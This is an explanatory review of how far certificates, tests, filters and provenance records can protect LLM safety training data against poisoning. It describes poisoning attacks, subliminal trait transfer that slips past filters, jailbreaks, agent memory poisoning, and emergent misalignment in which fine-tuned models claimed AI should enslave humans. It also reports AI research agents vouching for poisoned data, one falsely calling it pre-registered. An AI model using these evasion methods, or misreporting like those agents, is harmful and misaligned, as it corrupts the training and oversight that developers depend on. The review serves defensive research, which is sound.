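A filter that labels every prompt "harmful" has an unlimited certified radius but has learned nothing. Small shards can produce a milder version of this problem. Shard models trained on ten refusal examples each may have large radii mainly because they all started as the same pretrained model.

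The developer can check how much of the certified accuracy comes from pretraining by running the pretrained model on the test prompts before any safety training. Suppose it answers 140 of 200 prompts correctly, and the shard models' vote gets those 140 and another 40 right. Certified accuracy at a budget of five changes is 72%, or 144 prompts. Those 144 could include all 140 that the pretrained model already answered correctly, which would leave only four certified prompts among the 40 corrected by safety training. Certified accuracy on those 40 better measures how well the certificate protects what the model learned from the safety data.

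Comparisons between training methods need the same check. Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO. They may be right, but a method that changes the pretrained model less will also tend to get larger certified radii.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer draws 300 prompts at random from a log of user requests and finds no unsafe answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. More generally, if *n* random prompts produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

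Many public safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass these tests without a failure. The table extends that calculation to two larger test sets.

| Prompts tested without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance that a model failing 0.1% of the time passes |
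|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 (largest set reviewed) | 0.14% | 12% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 5% |

A developer can combine such a test with a poisoning certificate by passing an answer only if it is safe and has a radius of at least 5, meaning that no five changes to the training data could alter it. If all 300 answers pass, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of prompts like those in the log would get answers that pass. If 15 fail, that figure drops to about 92%.

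Judging whether an unchanged output is safe requires a reliable way to recognise unsafe answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which measured misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same outputs with different judges or thresholds.

The sampling also has to match the claim. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that leading developers had published. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's came from counting tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each. Three hundred attempts at one task can bound the failure rate only for that task.

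### Prompts that an attacker chooses

An attacker can use a trigger phrase in every prompt, even if it appears in only one ordinary request in a million. The chance that any of 300 random prompts contains such a phrase is 0.03%. Even if a prompt has a poisoning certificate, the answer may be unsafe, because users can often get past a model's refusals without any poisoning, by using wordings called jailbreaks.

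Some certificates cover small changes to the prompt. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) run the model on many copies of a prompt, each with most of the user's tokens hidden at random. A vote across the model's outputs determines whether it refuses. The system prompt and formatting stay visible in every copy, and the proof assumes that the attacker cannot change them.

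Suppose a request has 100 tokens and each copy shows ten of them. If an attacker changes five tokens, 58% of the copies show none of the changed tokens, so their votes stay the same. The other 42% could all switch. Refusal is therefore certain to win only if it starts with more than 92% of the votes. If the attacker changed seven tokens, over half the copies would show at least one of them, and no certificate would be possible.

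The condition printed in Cheng and colleagues' paper is too weak. If *P* is the share of copies that show no changed token, refusal needs a lead of more than 2(1 − *P*), but the paper requires only 1 − 2*P*. If half the tokens are visible and one is changed, any majority would meet the paper's condition. Yet the changed token appears in half the copies, so it could cut the vote for refusal from 60% to 10%. Radii calculated this way may be too large.

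The measured results do not depend on that formula. On Llama 3, the method reduced the success rate of one kind of automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, with 94.1% utility on harmless requests.

Other certificates depend on assumptions about how attacks behave. SmoothLLM, an earlier method, randomly changes characters and assumes that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack will probably fail. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that the earlier methods cover only single prompts and proposes a bound for whole conversations.

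Each single-prompt method covers only a particular prompt and small changes to it. An attacker who rewords a dangerous request can change most of its tokens while keeping its meaning, so these certificates cannot replace a test of whether the model recognises dangerous requests in general.

### Data that is wrong throughout

A poisoning budget is meant for a dataset that is mostly correct. If a labelling guide wrongly lists advice on stalking as harmless, every shard contains the same mistake. The shard models will then agree on the wrong answer, and that answer will have a large certified radius.

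A language model that writes the data can introduce this kind of flaw without any visible mistake. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes text unrelated to it, and a "student" model trained on that text picks up the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the animal and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. For some animals, the student then named the same animal as its favourite.

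They found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that training on the numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the effect almost disappeared. The vector affects number sequences differently in each model, which would explain why the trait does not usually pass between different models.

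The original effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 13% when the test had no system prompt.

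A variant called Phantom Transfer is more robust (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *Phantom Transfer*). The researchers asked a teacher model to answer ordinary requests briefly while feeling positive about a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, then filtered out anything that seemed to refer to the target. Models from other families still picked up the preference when trained on the filtered data. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion in 64% of answers after training on data from Google's Gemma 3, even with a random tenth of the examples removed. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

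These datasets consisted entirely of the teacher's answers, so no certificate based on the number of poisoned examples would apply. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments. An attack with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000. Limiting the share of the data that any one model writes might therefore help against this attack.

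A model that only judges answers can also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write several number sequences for each prompt. A judge told to love cats then chose the best and worst. After DPO on those choices, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. When the labels were reversed, it was 7.9 points lower. The effects were small, and less consistent for some animals, but each comparison carried only one bit of information from the judge.

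An attacker may be able to poison a dataset just by selecting from existing examples, without writing or labelling any. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) started with 740,000 genuine preference pairs and selected 25,000 to transmit sycophancy or misalignment. It favoured pairs whose preferred answer became relatively more likely when a model was given a prompt describing the trait. Relative to the full pool, the attack consists of 715,000 deletions, far outside any certified radius. Developers who pick a small safety set from a large pool are vulnerable if an attacker can influence the selection. The paper also describes a search method that recovers prompts reflecting the hidden trait, which could help developers check such a set.

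### Narrow data with broad effects

Training examples can also affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. 20% of the model's answers to a set of questions unrelated to coding were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

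It did not occur when the code was secure, or when the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intention implied by the answers matters more than the code. If so, someone could make a harmless dataset harmful by deleting one sentence from a shared prompt template, without changing any answers.

Insecure code can also enter a dataset by accident. None of the examples are then poisoned, so a certificate for the resulting misaligned answers would be valid. The developer can find the problem only by testing the model on subjects outside its training data. The format of those tests also matters, because misalignment was more common when questions resembled the training examples, such as when the model had to answer in Python.

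Nobody can yet predict reliably which narrow datasets will have broad effects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers still disagree about whether these effects come from a hidden "persona" in the model, the intention implied by the data, or the training process.

### What readers and filters miss

People can read all of a small dataset. At two minutes per example, one person could read 1,000 in about 33 hours. Readers should catch openly harmful answers and labels they know are wrong, but they may miss poison that looks ordinary.

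Automated filters often miss poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 of them into 5,040 ordinary maths examples. Most of the filters it tried found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

Draganov and colleagues tested two filters, one based on unusual word frequencies and one that asked a language model to judge the data. Both removed every example in a standard attack that inserts a strange trigger word. Neither removed more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer examples, even when the judge was told the target and how the attack worked. They also removed a similar share of clean data. Having another model reword every answer lowered GPT-4.1's rate of naming Catholicism only from 64% to 44%.

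The poisoned examples also looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, who did not formally test human reviewers. Questioning the trained model worked better than inspecting the examples. An automated judge flagged a problem in every test of a model poisoned with the ordinary version of the attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. This check was much less reliable when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

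Filtering can also fail on data that nobody has poisoned. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) trained models on 1,000 chat examples that had passed content moderation, and this still increased misalignment. A filter guided by predictions of the data's effects reduced the increase on a multiple-choice test. In a broader audit of GPT-4.1, the increase was 0.09 with this filter and 0.13 with no filter, a difference within the margin of error.

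AI reviewers may miss poisoned data or even vouch for it. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI research agents that had retrieved a poisoned dataset flagged it only about 7% of the time. One agent wrongly said that the dataset was pre-registered (that its creators had published their plans in advance).

Some patterns show up only across many examples. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts mention chemistry and half the answers are refusals. An attacker can rearrange the answers so that chemistry prompts get fewer refusals and other prompts get more, without changing either total. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks of this kind. A developer who suspects a link between chemistry and refusals can easily check for it. But a dataset described by 100 yes-or-no features has 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million groups of four, so nobody can check every possible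 link by hand.

### Why the content alone may not reveal an attack

Several results from 2026 suggest that better filters cannot fully solve this problem. They come from research on control systems and on the memories of AI agents, so they apply to safety training only by analogy.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) studies controllers designed from recorded sensor readings, some of which an attacker can change. It proves that the same record can come from one system without an attack or from another system with one. For example, a recorded reading of 5 could be the true reading, or an attacker could have subtracted 2 from a true reading of 7. A detector that uses only the record must give the same result in both cases.

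The proof assumes a linear system whose workings are unknown and an attacker who can write anything into the unprotected records. Knowing how the sensors relate to the system can help, because the readings may then contradict one another, but knowing how many sensors the attacker could have reached does not.

The equivalent for safety data would be 20 questions about pesticides, all labelled harmless. Either the developer's policy allows such questions or someone has changed the labels, and the file looks the same in both cases. A reviewer needs to know the policy to tell which has happened.

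Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found a similar limit when screening an agent's stored memories. A screening system that caught 83% of hidden instructions rejected none of 360 plainly worded false statements. These made up 1.2% of the memories but reduced the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. One gave the wrong number of playlists on a user's Spotify account, which a filter would need the correct number to reject.

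*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) presents a proof that no fixed filter based only on content can guarantee protection for an agent's memory. The proof assumes that an attacker can always write fluent text close in meaning to the user's question, and that adding a false claim barely changes the text's measured meaning. The theorem is worded too broadly, because a filter that rejects everything, or one with a list of correct answers, would block the attack. The argument does apply to filters that check only whether a text is fluent and relevant.

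None of this contradicts poisoning certificates, which limit the damage from poisoned examples without identifying them. Sharma excludes such methods from the theorem for this reason and uses one in the proposed defence.

### Recording where the data came from

If the developer cannot tell from the content whether data is poisoned, they need evidence about who produced it. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. When Sharma's system accepted only signed memories, the success rate of attacks by people without the key fell from at least 93% to zero.

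Signatures do not stop authorised users from adding false data. For this case, Sharma has the agent answer five times, each time with five memories drawn at random from the 20 most relevant, and takes the majority answer. A single poisoned memory among the 20 has a 25% chance of appearing in each draw. The chance that it appears in at least three of the five draws is 10.4%, which is the guaranteed upper limit on the attack's success rate. The measured rate was 8.0%.

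A record of each example's origin also helps, provided the record stays attached when the example is rewritten. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, studies attackers who "launder" untrusted text, for example by getting an agent to summarise it. In Louck's model, defences can fail if they judge the text itself or rely on a record of how it was produced that can be altered. The proposed system records the origin when the text first arrives and keeps the "untrusted" label on every summary. Untrusted text can trigger an important action only if the user approves or two independent trusted sources confirm it.

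A computer checked this result for a small model with three memory slots, and Louck extends it to larger systems partly by hand. The result also depends on the original labels being correct. Safety datasets go through similar rewriting. When a language model rewrites prompts from public datasets, as in Wu and Wei's probe data, a record that names only that model doesn't show where the prompts came from.

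The source of data is an imperfect guide to whether the data is correct. Karunanidhi's system ranked memories from untrusted sources lower. This penalty made no measurable difference at its original setting, and a stronger setting worked by excluding nearly all untrusted memories. In a test where the correct answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4%. A safety team that rejected all outside data could lose the examples it most needs, such as real attacks reported by users.

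### Independent copies and trusted sets

Having several teams label the same data independently can limit an attacker who controls one team to a small number of changes. Suppose three teams each label the same 500 prompts as harmful or harmless, and the developer keeps the majority label. An attacker who controls one team decides the majority label only where the other two teams disagree. If they disagree on 5% of the prompts, the attacker can change at most 25 labels instead of 500. Rosenfeld and colleagues' classifier of dogs and fish still had a certified accuracy above 50% with 5% of its labels flipped.

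The teams must not share a source, such as one language model that labels the prompts for all three.

Written answers are harder to duplicate because two good refusals rarely match word for word. Narang and colleagues' consensus method avoids this problem by having models trained on different datasets write new answers together. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that the method suits cases where a minority of datasets carry a hidden trait, but does not prevent a model from learning the trait from any one dataset.

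Many other defences compare suspicious data with a small set that the developer trusts. This becomes circular for safety data, because the safety set is often itself the small, carefully made set used to correct a model trained on much messier data, so there may be nothing cleaner to compare it with. A developer who had enough trusted examples of the same behaviour could train on those instead.

A smaller trusted set can still be useful for testing. If a model has no failures on 50 randomly drawn prompts labelled by trusted staff, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6%. Different people should write the test and the training data, so that one person can't corrupt both.

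### How much trust each measure needs

| Measure | What the developer has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning certificate | The limit on the number of changes, the training code and the pretrained model | The clean data teaches the wrong behaviour |
| Reading every example | The readers' honesty and knowledge | The poison looks ordinary |
| Signatures | The key and everyone who can use it | An authorised person signs bad data |
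| Recorded origins | The labels made when the data arrived | A trusted source is wrong |
| Three independent teams | That at least two are honest and do not share a source | The teams make the same mistake |
| Trusted test set | The people who wrote and stored it | The test leaves out the dangerous prompts |

The main advantage of a certificate over the other measures is that the developer doesn't have to trust any particular contributor. Its guarantee holds only if the number of changes is limited, and the other measures can help enforce that limit. For example, if signatures identify every contributor, and the system lets each add at most five examples and change nothing else, a radius of 5 covers the changes any one dishonest contributor could make.
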